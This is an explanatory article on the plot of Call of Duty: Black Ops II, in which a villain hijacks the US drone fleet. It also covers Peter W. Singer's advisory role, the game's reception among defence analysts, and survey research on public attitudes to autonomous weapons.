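# Call of Duty: Black Ops II and its story of a hijacked military drone fleet

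## What happens in Black Ops II, and how is the drone fleet taken?

*Call of Duty: Black Ops II* is a first-person shooter, in which the player sees the action through a soldier's eyes. The American studio Treyarch developed it, and Activision published it on 13 November 2012 for Windows, PlayStation 3 and Xbox 360. Dave Anthony directed the game and wrote its story with Craig Houston and the screenwriter David S. Goyer. Activision estimated first-day sales at over half a billion dollars in its press release *Call Of Duty®: Black Ops II Delivers More Than $500 Million* (2012). Within a year, the game had sold more than 24 million copies. It came to PlayStation 4 and PlayStation 5 on 9 July 2026. Serin (2026), in *Call of Duty*, reported that these versions are re-releases rather than remasters, so new players see 2025 as Treyarch imagined it in 2012.

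The story is set in two periods. In the late 1980s the player mostly controls Alex Mason, a CIA operative. In 2025 the player usually controls his son David, a Navy SEAL commander codenamed Section. Both hunt Raul Menendez, a Nicaraguan arms dealer who by 2025 leads a worldwide movement and takes control of the US military's drones. The defence analyst Peter W. Singer advised Treyarch on the 2025 setting.

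The American admiral Tommy Briggs sums up the plot in a trailer line quoted in BreezeWiki's *Tommy Briggs*: "He doesn't need his own weapons, he's got ours." Menendez steals the drones, and they follow his orders rather than rebelling on their own.

### Drones, autonomous weapons and the command link

A remotely operated drone is an uncrewed vehicle that a person steers or directs from a distance. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. People confuse the two because neither needs anyone on board, but they differ in who picks the target. If a pilot at a desk watches a video feed, chooses a truck and fires, the aircraft is remotely operated. If the pilot sends the same aircraft to patrol a valley and it attacks whatever its software classes as an enemy truck, it is an autonomous weapon.

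Many of the drones and robot guns in *Black Ops II* can operate on their own or by remote control, according to *Call Of Duty*, an essay on the US Naval Institute's USNI Blog.

The command link is the data connection through which a drone receives orders and reports back. Over long distances, it usually passes through satellites. A remotely operated drone needs the link continuously. An autonomous weapon can operate longer without it, but its owners still need a connection to give it a new task or call it off. In both cases, anyone who can send orders that the machine accepts as genuine can direct it. Menendez therefore targets the network that commands the drones rather than capturing them one at a time.

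### Why Menendez wants the fleet

Menendez has political reasons for hating the United States, but his main reasons are personal. When he was a boy, the American owner of a warehouse burned it down for $11,000 of insurance money, and the fire disfigured Menendez's sister Josefina, who was sheltering inside. The CIA later assassinated his father, by then a drug trafficker. In 1986, during a raid on Menendez's compound in Nicaragua, the CIA operative Frank Woods threw a grenade that killed Josefina. Menendez survived, went into hiding and spent the next three decades gathering money, weapons and men.

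In 2014, under the name Odysseus, Menendez founded Cordis Die, a populist movement against what he called the corrupt capitalist "1%". It spread through social networks, and by 2025 it has two billion followers. According to his biography on the Call of Duty Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia, most of them do not know that their leader is an arms smuggler. He steals the drones partly to clear the way for them.

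He also needs a world close to war. In 2018 he cripples China's stock exchanges with a cyberattack, and the United States is blamed. China responds by banning exports of rare earth elements, metals needed to make electronics, including military electronics. A second cold war follows between NATO and the Strategic Defense Coalition (SDC), an alliance led by China. Menendez secretly helps the SDC's chairman, Tian Zhao, while stirring up trouble between the two blocs. GamesBeat's *Treyarch unveils Call of Duty* reports that Anthony called China and the United States "pawns in a larger end game" when Treyarch presented the game to the press.

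### How the takeover works

The hijack depends on Celerium, a rare-earth material that the game's writers invented. Fans and characters also use the name for a computer chip made with the material and for the worm that the chip carries, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. The Call of Duty Wiki's plot summary describes the device as a quantum computer that can break into any system, and a single chip has more processing power than the whole US military network. The writers never explain how the device breaks into systems.

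The device's main developer is Chloe Lynch, a programmer who worked for Tacitus, a company that Menendez controls. In dialogue reproduced in BreezeWiki's *Chloe Lynch*, she tells David's team that shortly before resigning she wrote a Celerium worm that "could decrypt anything". That makes her the person most likely to stop it. On 12 June 2025 Menendez sends his lieutenant, DeFalco, to seize her from a floating resort in the Cayman Islands. The Americans already know there is a plot, because in April they raided a hidden laboratory in Myanmar, where an engineer handed them one of the chips and began to explain the plan before a gunman shot him.

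On 19 June American special forces catch Menendez on the island of Socotra, in Yemen, with the help of Farid, a CIA agent inside his organisation. They take him to the aircraft carrier USS *Barack Obama* for interrogation. Menendez wanted this to happen, because the carrier gives access to the US military's computer network. He has hidden a Celerium chip inside his false eye, which replaced the one Alex Mason shot out in 1986.

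Menendez is held in the ship's interrogation room with a chip in his eye. Javier Salazar, a member of David's team, has been working for him all along, and frees him when Menendez's mercenaries and drones attack the ship. Menendez then knocks out both David and Salazar, which keeps Salazar above suspicion for a little longer. The drones in this first attack belong to Menendez, who does not have the American ones yet.

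The attackers take over the carrier's security systems. Admiral Briggs, who commands the ship, restarts the whole system because he sees no other way to get them back. According to the dated timeline on the Call of Duty Wiki, the restart shuts down the ship's security, which lets Menendez through. This is good plotting and the least fantastic moment in the hijack. Menendez reaches the bridge, takes Briggs hostage and demands that the crew give way. Briggs orders Salazar and two other soldiers to shoot, but Salazar shoots the two soldiers instead.

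Menendez takes out his false eye and loads the worm into the ship's computers, from which it spreads into the US command network. The USNI Blog essay says the worm then attacks American satellites, and through them Menendez gains control of the entire drone fleet. Dialogue in the game supports this route. Lynch, if she is alive, works out that anyone controlling the satellites must relay the signal through proxies (intermediary computers that hide where a message comes from), and that one of these will lead back to the source. Menendez, meanwhile, leaves the carrier in a stolen jet.

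**The attack.** He sends the drones against Los Angeles on the same day, 19 June, while the leaders of the G20, the world's largest economies, are meeting there. He hopes to kill them and wreck the world economy. The date is also the anniversary of the warehouse fire, according to Moegirlpedia, a Chinese-language fan encyclopedia. David has to get the American president, Marion Bosworth, out of the city as drones bring down helicopters and mercenaries fire on the convoy. He eventually flies a fighter jet between the towers to protect her.

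The player fights through Los Angeles, but other cities are also under attack. Gamepressure's *CoD Black Ops 2* guide to this mission describes a scene in which Bosworth tells the Chinese prime minister, Chen, that Menendez has taken American drones and is attacking cities in both countries. Chen does not believe her unless the player has earlier brought about an alliance with China. His doubt is understandable, because the aircraft over his cities are American, China is in a cold war with the United States, and he has only the Americans' word that Menendez took the drones.

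**The control site.** The Americans trace the signal to a base in Haiti and storm it. David fights his way to the control room but fails to regain control of the drones. Fan accounts differ on what the base is for. In the game's mission description, quoted on the Call of Duty Wiki, the facility is "broadcasting the signal controlling the US drone fleet", but in the same wiki's biography of Menendez, the soldiers discover that he is not controlling the drones from there. In Moegirlpedia's version, the system is locked when David arrives. The base could be broadcasting orders that Menendez gives from elsewhere or gave in advance, in which case all three accounts are right.

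**The self-destruction.** Menendez now appears in a live broadcast, with the fleet in position over its targets. The world expects a massacre, but every drone blows itself up. The wiki's timeline and Moegirlpedia place the drones over New York, Shanghai and Washington, while the wiki's mission page mentions only New York. The longer list fits the story better, since Bosworth has already told Chen that Chinese cities are under attack.

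Menendez explains that he destroyed the fleet because the United States relies so heavily on drones that its armed forces are crippled without them. He tells Cordis Die to rise while the government cannot defend itself. The attack on Los Angeles did damage, but in the end the fleet is more useful to him destroyed than in operation.

### What the player can change

The player's choices cannot prevent the upload or save the fleet, but they affect how much the Americans lose along the way and what happens to Menendez afterwards.

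The first of these choices comes on the carrier's bridge, where the player controls Menendez, who is pointing a gun at Admiral Briggs. Shooting Briggs in the head dooms the ship, because nobody restarts its defences. If the player wounds him instead, he lives and switches them back on. If the player does nothing, Briggs lunges at Menendez and Salazar knocks Briggs unconscious, but he still survives and restarts the defences.

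The carrier survives only if Admiral Briggs is alive and China sends help. China helps only if the player has completed the Strike Force missions, optional missions set in 2025 in which the player commands soldiers and robots. Their results change the story, and the last one that matters here ends with the killing of Tian Zhao, after which China sides with the United States. Gamepressure's *CoD Black Ops 2* guide to the carrier mission quotes the game's summaries of the outcomes. If Briggs is alive but China doesn't help, the defences are too weak and the ship sinks. If China helps but Briggs is dead, hundreds of SDC drones arrive after the ship has already been destroyed.

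Keeping Lynch alive takes more work. The player must first rescue her, either at the resort or in a later Strike Force mission. She then survives the fight on the bridge only if Farid is there to protect her. For that, the player, while controlling Farid in Yemen, must have obeyed Menendez's order to shoot David's partner, Mike Harper. The carrier must also stay afloat, or she dies with the crew.

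Lynch's fate matters because Menendez has a second Celerium worm ready, aimed at power grids. If David captures Menendez and Lynch is alive, she finds and disables the worm, and Menendez stays in prison. Without her, a CIA technician, the subject of BreezeWiki's *CIA Nerd*, spends a year trying and failing to crack it. The power goes out at the prison, and Menendez escapes and murders Woods.

The player's last choice is whether to capture or kill Menendez. In Haiti, Menendez tries to slip away in an American uniform, but David corners him at gunpoint. Menendez begs to die, because Cordis Die can use a martyr. If the player shoots him, a video he recorded in advance appears on YouTube, in which he tells his followers to revolt. Riots spread, and the White House burns. Later games in the series treat this ending as the true one.

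## What does the game show about autonomous weapons and losing control of them?

### The machines and how far they act alone

Menendez attacks Los Angeles with large drone aircraft. Veloria (2012), in a GamesRadar+ analysis of the reveal trailer, described thousands of them attacking the city with missiles and machine guns. For much of the 2025 story, though, the player deals with smaller machines, which fight on both sides.

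The quadrotor is a small drone with four rotors, a camera and machine guns. The CLAW, short for Cognitive Land Assault Weapon, walks on four legs and carries a Gatling gun and a grenade launcher. Giant Bomb's pre-release preview compared it in size to a bear. Mark Lamia, the head of Treyarch, said in an AusGamers interview reposted by the blog Tekmode (2012) that four-legged robots could already carry heavy gear, and the designers asked how long it would be before someone mounted a camera or a weapon on one. The sentry drone, or ASD, runs on tracks and has a machine gun and a rocket launcher.

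These machines are hard to sort into autonomous weapons and remotely operated drones, because a player can often switch them from one to the other. The clearest case is the ASD, which is called the A.G.R. (Autonomous Ground Robot) in the online multiplayer mode. Left alone, it roams the map and fights by itself, but a player can take over the steering and the guns by pressing a button. The Call of Duty Wiki's *A.G.R* entry recommends doing so, because the robot wanders "rather aimlessly" on its own, while a person can drive it to where the enemies are. Its crate is labeled "Remote A.G.R.", which refers to both modes.

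Some of the multiplayer aircraft work the same way. According to CheatCC's guide to the game, a perk called Blind Eye hides a player from air support under software control, but the aircraft can still attack that player if a person overrides the software. The Hunter Killer, a flying drone also listed in the guide, is an autonomous weapon because after launch it seeks out the nearest enemy player or vehicle and tries to destroy it.

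The quadrotors in the story missions are partly autonomous. The player points a laser at enemy soldiers, and a squad of quadrotors flies over and shoots them. The player chooses the targets, and the software does the flying and aiming.

### What the player does with them

In the Pakistan mission, the player uses robots in several ways. According to Gamer Guides, the player first opens a garage door beside a flooded street. Two CLAWs go through it to the balconies on the left side of the street, and the player directs them at enemies from there. Later the player controls both directly, switching between them to hold off a large attack. One of them, Brutus, has a flamethrower that works only if the player hacked the machine earlier. Near the end, the player chooses between driving a car and flying an armed drone.

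In Strike Force missions, the player can view the battlefield from above and give orders using data from drones and sensors, or take direct control of a single soldier, quadrotor, CLAW or ASD. GamesBeat reported from a 2012 demonstration that the player can switch during a firefight, and so can outflank an enemy by taking control of another unit.

In one of these missions, dated 5 June 2025, the Americans have to protect the president of Afghanistan from assassination while his convoy drives through a valley. David Mason thinks sending ground troops is too risky. According to the Call of Duty Wiki's *Second Cold War* entry, quadrotors and ASDs guard the convoy instead. The usual military argument for robots is a good one here, because no American dies when the enemy destroys an ASD. An army also comes to rely on its machines through a series of sensible decisions like this one. Two weeks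 later in the story, Menendez takes advantage of that reliance.

The player can also steal robots with an optional perk called the Access Kit, which lets David open locked crates and hack computers. In several missions, one of those computers controls an ASD, such as the one in the Myanmar laboratory or the one named Buster at the Cayman Islands resort. Once hacked, the robot fights for the player, and the game rewards players who keep it from being destroyed.

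The last of these thefts takes place in Haiti. Gamer Guides places the console just before the large control room where David tries and fails to recover the American fleet, so the player can steal a sentry drone from Menendez's side minutes before learning that Menendez's own theft can't be undone. In both thefts, the machines still move, aim and fire as their makers intended, and only their targets have changed. Menendez's theft is larger because he goes through a network on which the whole fleet depends, while David needs a separate computer for each robot. That network is a shared point of failure, meaning one component whose capture affects every machine connected to it.

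Players also had the most trouble controlling their units in Strike Force. Game Informer (2012) found that squads "rarely reacted to my commands", and its reviewer had to restart one mission because a glitch blocked the last required action. MTV's *Treyarch Changes The Ground War In 'Call of Duty* called the software behind the units "simply dumb" because it walked them into enemy gunfire. CinemaBlend complained that the player does most of the work, and The Escapist advised fighting alone rather than trusting soldiers to follow orders.

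These complaints are about a video game's programming in 2012, and they apply to the human soldiers as much as to the robots, so they shouldn't be read as a comment on real weapons. Yet they do make the game play differently from its story, in which a fleet of machines carries out one man's orders across several cities. In play, the surest way to get a robot to do anything useful is to control it yourself.

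### Three ways to lose control

"Losing control" of a weapon can mean at least three things. In a hostile takeover, an adversary gives the orders, though the machine itself may be working perfectly. In a malfunction, the machine does something that nobody ordered or wanted, because of a software fault, a broken part or a situation that its designers did not foresee. In the third case, a machine might pursue aims of its own and work against its owners because their orders conflict with those aims.

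In *Black Ops II*, the US military loses control of its drones because an enemy takes them over. Lamia told AusGamers that Menendez "steals the keys to the US military infrastructure" and turns America's advantage in robotics against it. The drones work as well for him as they did for the military. Lamia also gave a design reason for the theft. It lets players fight beside the machines early on and against them later, and enemies that fly or walk on four legs call for different tactics from human ones.

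Malfunction features in the game's advertising but hardly comes up in the campaign. The closest example is a wrecked ASD, which, according to the Call of Duty Wiki, spins in all directions and chases the nearest enemy before exploding, and the blast can kill. But battle damage causes this behaviour, and the designers included it as a hazard for the player to dodge.

Outside the game, one of the main objections to autonomous weapons is that they may malfunction. In March 2026, WBUR broadcast Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, explaining why he would not give the US military an unrestricted version of the company's model Claude (WBUR, 2026). He said that today's AI systems are "nowhere near reliable enough to make fully autonomous weapons" because they have a basic unpredictability that nobody has solved. He raised oversight as a separate issue.

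A more reliable drone would be no protection against Menendez, because it would also carry out his orders more reliably. An off switch is useful against a malfunction but much less useful against a hijacker who controls it. If the American drones had a self-destruct command as a safeguard against capture, Menendez used that safeguard to finish his attack. Protecting against a takeover requires checking that orders are genuine, keeping one break-in from reaching every machine, and watching the people who have access.

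No machine in *Black Ops II* has aims of its own. The drones attack Los Angeles because of Menendez's grievance, so a player who finishes the game more worried about a robot uprising is worried about something it does not depict.

### Would the plot work without autonomy?

If the drones only follow orders, their ability to act alone may not matter. Much of the hijack would work just as well against remotely operated aircraft, which might even be easier to ground because they need the command link all the time.

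Using the fleet would be harder, because somebody has to fly each aircraft or at least choose its targets. The Americans who normally did so would refuse to bomb Los Angeles, so Menendez would need his own operators, perhaps thousands of them, who were skilled, willing to kill civilians and able to keep the plan secret. He could not recruit them from Cordis Die's many followers without revealing to those followers what he really is.

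Because the drones are autonomous, Menendez doesn't need to recruit people to carry out his attack. He can tell the fleet what to attack and leave the rest to software. The Call of Duty Wiki's long account of the battle mentions no drone pilots on his side, and he can hardly be steering thousands of aircraft by hand, since he leaves the carrier in a jet that same day. On the carrier's bridge, two ordinary soldiers stand between Menendez and the computers, and he gets past them only because Salazar shoots them. The scene suggests that people who refuse to cooperate can be a real obstacle, and a stolen drone has no one aboard to refuse.

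This is the best argument that autonomy matters to the story, but it has limits. Menendez still needs many people. Mercenaries board the carrier, serve as snipers and machine-gunners in Los Angeles while the drones attack from above, and guard the base in Haiti in large numbers. Above all, he needs Salazar, because he can't use his chip to break into computers while he is locked in an interrogation room. Autonomy saves him labour once he has the fleet but does little to help him steal it, and a single loyal officer in Salazar's place could have stopped the theft.

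### The fleet as a dependence

The hostile takeover ends when the drones blow themselves up, but the United States still depends on them for work it can't do well without them. It would be in the same position if a saboteur had burned them in their hangars. This problem has little to do with autonomy, because an army that relied as heavily on remotely operated drones, or on one model of tank, could be disarmed in the same way.

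In an interview before the game came out, Lamia described the "flipside" of major advances in robotics as "the dependencies on that" (GameWatcher, 2012). The story makes this dependence worse in two ways. The Americans lose the whole fleet at once, which leaves them no time to adapt as they might if they were losing aircraft gradually in a war. China's ban on rare-earth exports would presumably also make new drones slow to build.

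The game is less clear about how helpless the Americans are. Menendez has supposedly taken every drone they own, yet during the battle for Los Angeles David uses friendly quadrotors to distract the machine-gun nests. According to the Call of Duty Wiki's *Judgment Day* entry, in Haiti he has two friendly CLAWs named Primus and Magnus, and he can find a crate of quadrotors and call down a strike from a weapon high above the battlefield. The simplest explanation is that Treyarch did not want to take away the player's equipment for the last two missions. Another possible explanation, within the story, is that a robot taking orders from a nearby soldier does not need the satellites Menendez captured.

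The most useful American machine that day is a crewed FA38 fighter. A pilot named Anderson uses it to cover the president's convoy, and when she is hurt, David flies it himself. Anything not controlled through the captured network still works. That supports the point about dependence, but it also casts some doubt on Menendez's boast that the American military is crippled. He makes it in a speech meant to start an uprising, so he has good reason to exaggerate. Still, the boast may be partly true, since the rioters set fire to the White House in the ending where David shoots him.

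### The aftermath in the sequels

*Black Ops III* (2015) takes place in 2065, forty years after the attack. According to GamesBeat's preview, the world has built an air-defence system that can shoot down uncrewed aircraft, to prevent another drone war. The system has largely cancelled out rival nations' air power. Jason Blundell, who directed the campaign, told GamesBeat that this "returned the focus of combat to boots on the ground".

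Robots also fight on the ground in the game. Call of Duty Wiki describes two-legged combat robots fighting beside human infantry. In the mission that GamesBeat saw, fewer than 1,000 Egyptian soldiers are holding out against enemy robots in Cairo.

Air defences of this sort destroy a drone regardless of who commands it, so nobody has to work out whether it has been hijacked. They do not make drones harder to hijack. The player can still take over a drone in flight, and Digital Trends described an ability called "protocol override", which changes whom an enemy robot identifies as friend or foe. This ability works like the Access Kit, except that the player does not have to go to a computer to use it.

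Soldiers in 2065 also have an implant that connects their brains to their weapons and to one another. The main threat in the story is Corvus, an artificial mind that emerged during secret experiments with the implants. It spreads through them from one user to the next and makes each user obsessed with finding a frozen forest, which the experimenters had asked their subjects to imagine. This story, set long after Menendez's death, does involve a machine with aims of its own, although mission reports in the game reveal that much of what the player sees is a simulation.

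*Black Ops 7* (2025) is set in 2035, ten years after the hijack. Yale Miller, Treyarch's director of production, confirmed in Windows Central's *We wanted to do something that was absolutely unique* that the studio counts both earlier games as part of the series' official history. In the new story, Menendez, whom David killed in 2025, appears in an online video. He calls that year's attacks "just the beginning" and promises to act again within three days. The Guild, a technology company led by Emma Kagan, offers to defend humanity against him.

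The Guild faked the video. Kagan plans to release a toxin that causes terrifying hallucinations, blame Menendez, and profit when her company comes to the rescue. She doesn't need to hijack anything, because people who remember 2025 are ready to believe that Menendez is back and to welcome whoever promises to stop him. David's team destroys the factory where The Guild makes the toxin and captures Kagan, but her deputy, Alden Dorne, escapes and begins gathering the company's forces elsewhere.

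## What did Peter W. Singer contribute, and did the game influence defence thinking?

In 2012 Singer directed the 21st Century Defense Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. His book *Wired for War* (2009) covers the spread of military robots and the legal and moral questions they raise. He had also consulted for the US Defense Department and the FBI, according to the McGill Reporter's *Four burning questions for P.W. Singer* (2012). Because he was already advising officials about military robots when he began advising the game's studio, it is harder to tell how much the game itself influenced anyone in Washington.

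### Singer's work for Treyarch

Singer told Yannick LeJacq, in the Wall Street Journal's *Secrets of Call of Duty* (2012), that Treyarch seemed at first to want only a "technology guy" to suggest gadgets. The job expanded into discussions about what the world would look like in 2025 and who would be fighting whom, and then into settings, characters and missions.

He also gave the studio a master list of weapons technology in three groups: technologies already in use that few people had noticed, prototypes, and projects that existed only as research. He contrasted these with completely made-up technology, which he jokingly called "Kertuffuleniam". The drones that attack Los Angeles in the game fit his categories, but Celerium, the device used to hijack them, is the sort of invention he was joking about.

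The armed quadrotor is a good example of how Singer worked. In Venables's *Peter Singer* (2012), an interview for Forbes, he said that most of the military's attention had gone to large drones such as the Cessna-sized Predator. He also saw a trend towards small ones such as the Raven, which a soldier in Afghanistan launched by throwing it while running. Police forces and hobbyists were already flying quadrotors, some costing about $300. Singer and the studio imagined one with a weapon attached and controls simple enough for a non-pilot.

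Singer steered Treyarch towards tension between the United States and China about a year and a half before the Pentagon announced its shift of attention to the Pacific. He told the Wall Street Journal that the best stories of the Cold War were James Bond films, in which a third party, such as Goldfinger or the organisation Spectre, was usually trying to start the war. Menendez plays that role in *Black Ops II*. GamesBeat reported that Singer also told the team that countries would fight over rare earth elements, and China's export ban in the story follows from that.

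It is less clear who thought of hijacking the drones. Anthony told AFP, in *Washington's experts recruit 'Call of Duty' creator* (2014), that the plot came out of putting Singer, the screenwriter David Goyer and the retired Marine officer Oliver North in a room together. Peck wrote in *Since When Does Brookings Make Video Games?* (2012) that the plot rested on Singer's "real-world analysis", which credits him with the groundwork rather than the idea. Singer told Venables about two real cases that he and the studio had discussed. Insurgents in Iraq had watched the video feed from American Predators, and a University of Texas team had shown that a drone's satellite positioning could be spoofed, or fed false signals that it accepts as real. He said the game's makers "took inspiration from" the second case. These cases may well have suggested the theft, but watching a drone's video or misleading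 one aircraft about its position falls far short of commanding a fleet.

Singer said of the result, "This is not a predictor," in Live Science's *New Game's Fictional Drone Inspires US Military*, because many futures were possible, although he thought people could already pick out the trends that would matter. At Treyarch, Lamia cared even less about accuracy. He told the Wall Street Journal that he wanted a game that "feels plausibly authentic", and that the experts' information was "inspirational, not directive". His designers gave the player a gun sight for finding enemies behind cover, reasoning that airport scanners might one day shrink to that size, and he did not care whether anyone ever built one.

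Singer took the job partly because *Call of Duty* was popular with soldiers, and he hoped to have some real influence through it. But Lamia said the studio had no interest in influencing how anyone developed weapons. Activision, however, advertised the game as a warning about real weapons.

### The promotional film

In the spring of 2012 Activision released a documentary in short parts, with Singer and North as its main speakers. North had worked for the National Security Council under President Reagan and was a central figure in the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used the proceeds to fund the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. A court convicted him, but he won on appeal. He briefed the *Black Ops II* team on covert work, including false passports, drops of illicit cash and deals with dictators in hotel rooms. Anthony said in Raw Story's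 *The military-entertainment complex* (2014) that North's memories of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, gave the writers details they could not have found elsewhere.

*Anonymous as cyber-terrorists hacking drones for targeted killings in Black Ops 2?* (Storm, 2012) lists the film's chapters. Two cover the history of military technology and the machines that already existed. "The Oops Moment" deals with deadly mistakes, "When the Enemy Steals the Keys" with hackers, and "Black Ops" with special forces. The film therefore treats malfunction and hostile takeover as separate dangers.

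In the film, Singer says that technology is arriving faster than people can react to it and that the gap is growing (Shacknews, *Black Ops 2 documentary describes the future of war*). North is more alarming, saying, "I worry about a guy who wants to hijack all the planes." That is close to Menendez's plan, but North was by then promoting a finished story, so the remark doesn't establish whether the idea was his. Kotaku noticed that when North says the enemy could be anyone, the film cuts to a Guy Fawkes mask, the emblem of the hacker movement Anonymous.

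Paolo Pedercini, who makes political video games and teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised the film in Kotaku Australia before the game came out. He admired *Wired for War*, which had inspired his own game *Unmanned*, and he thought it unusual and rather brave for a big publisher to connect a shooter with a live political debate. In the book, Singer asks whether robots will make governments readier to use force, and who is responsible when an autonomous machine kills someone: the people who deployed it, their commander, the engineer or the programmer. Pedercini found no hint of these questions in the film. In his view, Activision used Singer only to say that the future had arrived and that robots might have dangerous bugs, and used North to frighten viewers.

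Pedercini also objected to the film's remedy. By his account, the film leaves out the law and recommends secret operations by the soldiers least subject to it. He saw no logical connection between hackers taking over weapons and the need for such operations, and he pointed out that governments keep them secret partly to avoid public scrutiny and the laws of war.

The story makes the omission easier because Menendez steals the drone and orders the attack, so he is clearly to blame. It is harder to assign blame when a drone attacks civilians because of a software fault. A writer could still have asked who connected the whole fleet to one network, and whether that person should answer for it.

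### The Pentagon and the quadrotor

The most widely repeated sign that the game influenced the military comes from an advertisement. On 23 April 2012 Treyarch released an online video in which a man with a Russian accent shows off a quadrotor armed with a machine gun. Two weeks later Singer told Peck that a Pentagon office had seen it and was asking, "Why can't we have this?"

In November, Singer told Venables an expanded version of the story. He said people in the office had complained that a "crazy Russian guy" had a better drone than the whole Marine Corps, and that the game had brought forward the future it was meant to depict. He called it an example of fiction inspiring people to build something, as when the inventor of the mobile phone saw Captain Kirk's communicator on *Star Trek*. He thought fiction also shaped expectations, because officials asking for money can explain a complicated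 project by comparing it to something their listeners have seen on screen.

Singer is the only source for this story, and he had helped to design the drone. The story is plausible, since an official who saw a cheap weapon on YouTube might well ask why the Marines did not have one, but Singer did not name the office or say that it ordered or tested anything. There is also some doubt about what the office saw, because Singer called the machine a working version while Live Science described the video as a mock demonstration. Singer also said that the technology was already heading towards small armed drones, so their later appearance would not show that the advertisement had hastened them.

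The game's influence on Singer himself is easier to establish. He said in Fox News' *Call of Duty video game could reshape real warfare* that working on the game had "definitely" helped his non-fiction work, because Treyarch asked him questions about future wars and decisive weapons that he also had to answer for the government. He was then leading a series of workshops for the US military on the same subject. He now also runs a company called Useful Fiction, according to his website.

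### The Atlantic Council and Adam Elkus

A second case has more evidence behind it. Steven Grundman, who had held several Pentagon posts in the 1990s, was watching his son play *Black Ops II* and found the story so realistic that he tracked Anthony down and invited him to Washington to join a panel on the future of war. Anthony told Piesing (2015), in *Call of Duty designer Dave Anthony is advising America on the threats*, that he at first suspected a practical joke by his old colleagues.

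In September 2014 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank where Grundman worked, made Anthony an unpaid fellow. According to the council's *Call of Duty Writer and Director Dave Anthony Named Nonresident Fellow* (2014), he was to help a project that searched fiction and interactive media for insights into future conflict. In a statement quoted by AFP, the council argued that officials could not keep up with the pace of change and that artists would ask questions that "challenge assumptions".

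Anthony gave his first public talk there on 1 October. According to the Atlantic Council's *The future of unknown conflict*, he said that the government was good at reacting to attacks but bad at preventing them. He recommended treating future attacks as if they had already happened, listing the likely ones and looking for measures that would help against several of them. One of his videos showed Iran hacking an American drone and using it against Americans, so the hijack from *Black Ops II* reached an audience in Washington. Raw Story reported that, in the same period, Anthony also proposed having plainclothes soldiers guard schools and suggested that the government win the public over with the kind of marketing that game companies use.

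Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, objected in War on the Rocks' *Why “Call of Duty” May Not Help Us Predict Future Wars* (2014). He argued that defence analysts found the game's future convincing partly because Anthony had consulted many of them while making it. In his view, a rising China, a catastrophic cyberattack, a movement resembling Anonymous and drones out of control were all already common ideas in Washington, so analysts who admired the game were admiring their own assumptions.

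Singer fits this description well. He wrote about military robots in *Wired for War*, brought the same ideas to Treyarch, and then reported that a Pentagon office was impressed by one of the results. Grundman fits it less well because there is no sign that he advised the studio, though he had worked among people who thought similarly.

Elkus also complained that fiction only has to be possible, while governments with limited money have to consider what is probable. Anthony liked to cite an episode of the television series *The Lone Gunmen*, broadcast six months before the 11 September 2001 attacks, in which conspirators try to fly an airliner into the World Trade Center. Elkus replied that the conspirators in the episode belong to the US government, so anyone who had prepared for that plot would have been watching the wrong people. He proposed less fashionable games instead. In one, a supervillain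 tries and fails to cause a cyber catastrophe. In another, the player is a Ukrainian soldier under Russian artillery fire.

Anthony partly answered this. He told AFP that Washington had plenty of frightening scenarios and that the problem was a failure to prepare for them. If so, a scenario can be useful without being original or even correct in its details. A drone that checks whether its orders are genuine is harder to steal, whether the thief works for Iran or for Menendez. This is a better defence than the council's promise that artists would challenge assumptions, because Elkus was right that *Black Ops II* mostly repeats them.

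Elkus still saw a use for games, and suggested hiring more of Treyarch's team to build special versions in which policymakers could try out future wars. In War on the Rocks (2014), a professional wargamer explained how such versions would have to differ from commercial games. A commercial game handles supplies and legal permission with a few simple rules because players want to get on with the action. A professional game may be mainly about those things, and it feels like work. The findings of one therefore do not carry over to the other, though the methods of finding interesting problems can.

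A month later, Elkus (2014) praised part of the game in *What Black Ops 2 Gets Right About America’s Dirty Little Wars*, an article prompted by Noriega's lawsuit over his appearance in the game. Elkus said that Anthony was arguably ahead of the policy world in showing how messy secret operations and proxy wars are. He was praising the sort of material North had advised on, rather than the drones of 2025.

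### Fiction and public opinion

Singer told Fox News that far more people would play the game than had read his books. The game might therefore have influenced the public more than the Pentagon. The closest evidence for this comes from research on films, military games in general and attitudes to autonomous weapons.

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment on science fiction and "killer robots", which they summarised in Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so that the researchers could test whether a reminder of the films changed those views. They also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" turned people against the weapons. Neither the reminder nor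 the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they were asked about films first. The opposition alone is weak evidence that the stories influence their views, because fans may have differed from other people before they saw any films. The effect of question order is better evidence. However, the famous killer robots in films mostly act on their own, so fear of them does not necessarily imply fear of a person hijacking drones.

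Researchers have paid more attention to stories in which AI rebels than to those in which someone steals it. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States about four kinds of story: AI makes weapons stronger, AI overthrows its creators, AI raises doubts about what it means to be human, and AI becomes a companion or guardian. Menendez's hijacking fits none of these, though the drones he steals fit the first. Respondents knew little about AI weapons but leaned against them, and most supported regulation. The researchers did not claim that the stories caused these views.

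Games that warn about military AI may also weaken the warning. *Can Videogames Shape Public Understandings of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence?* (Franco and Qiao-Franco, 2025) examined 19 military games over six months, using players' YouTube recordings, fan wikis and forums. Many players first learned from games that armies might use AI. But unbeatable machines are no fun to fight, so developers make them easier to beat, and players get used to destroying robots in large numbers. *Black Ops II* has the same difficulty, since its drones must be powerful enough to cripple a superpower but weak enough for one player to defeat.

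More recent surveys point to other influences on opinion. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, questioned 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by a readiness to use military force. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, and moral opposition to letting machines decide who dies mattered mainly for that use.

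The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk changed support for autonomous weapons in similar ways in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Players of *Black Ops II* learn a lot about the enemy but very little about that risk, because the stolen drones attack the targets Menendez gives them.

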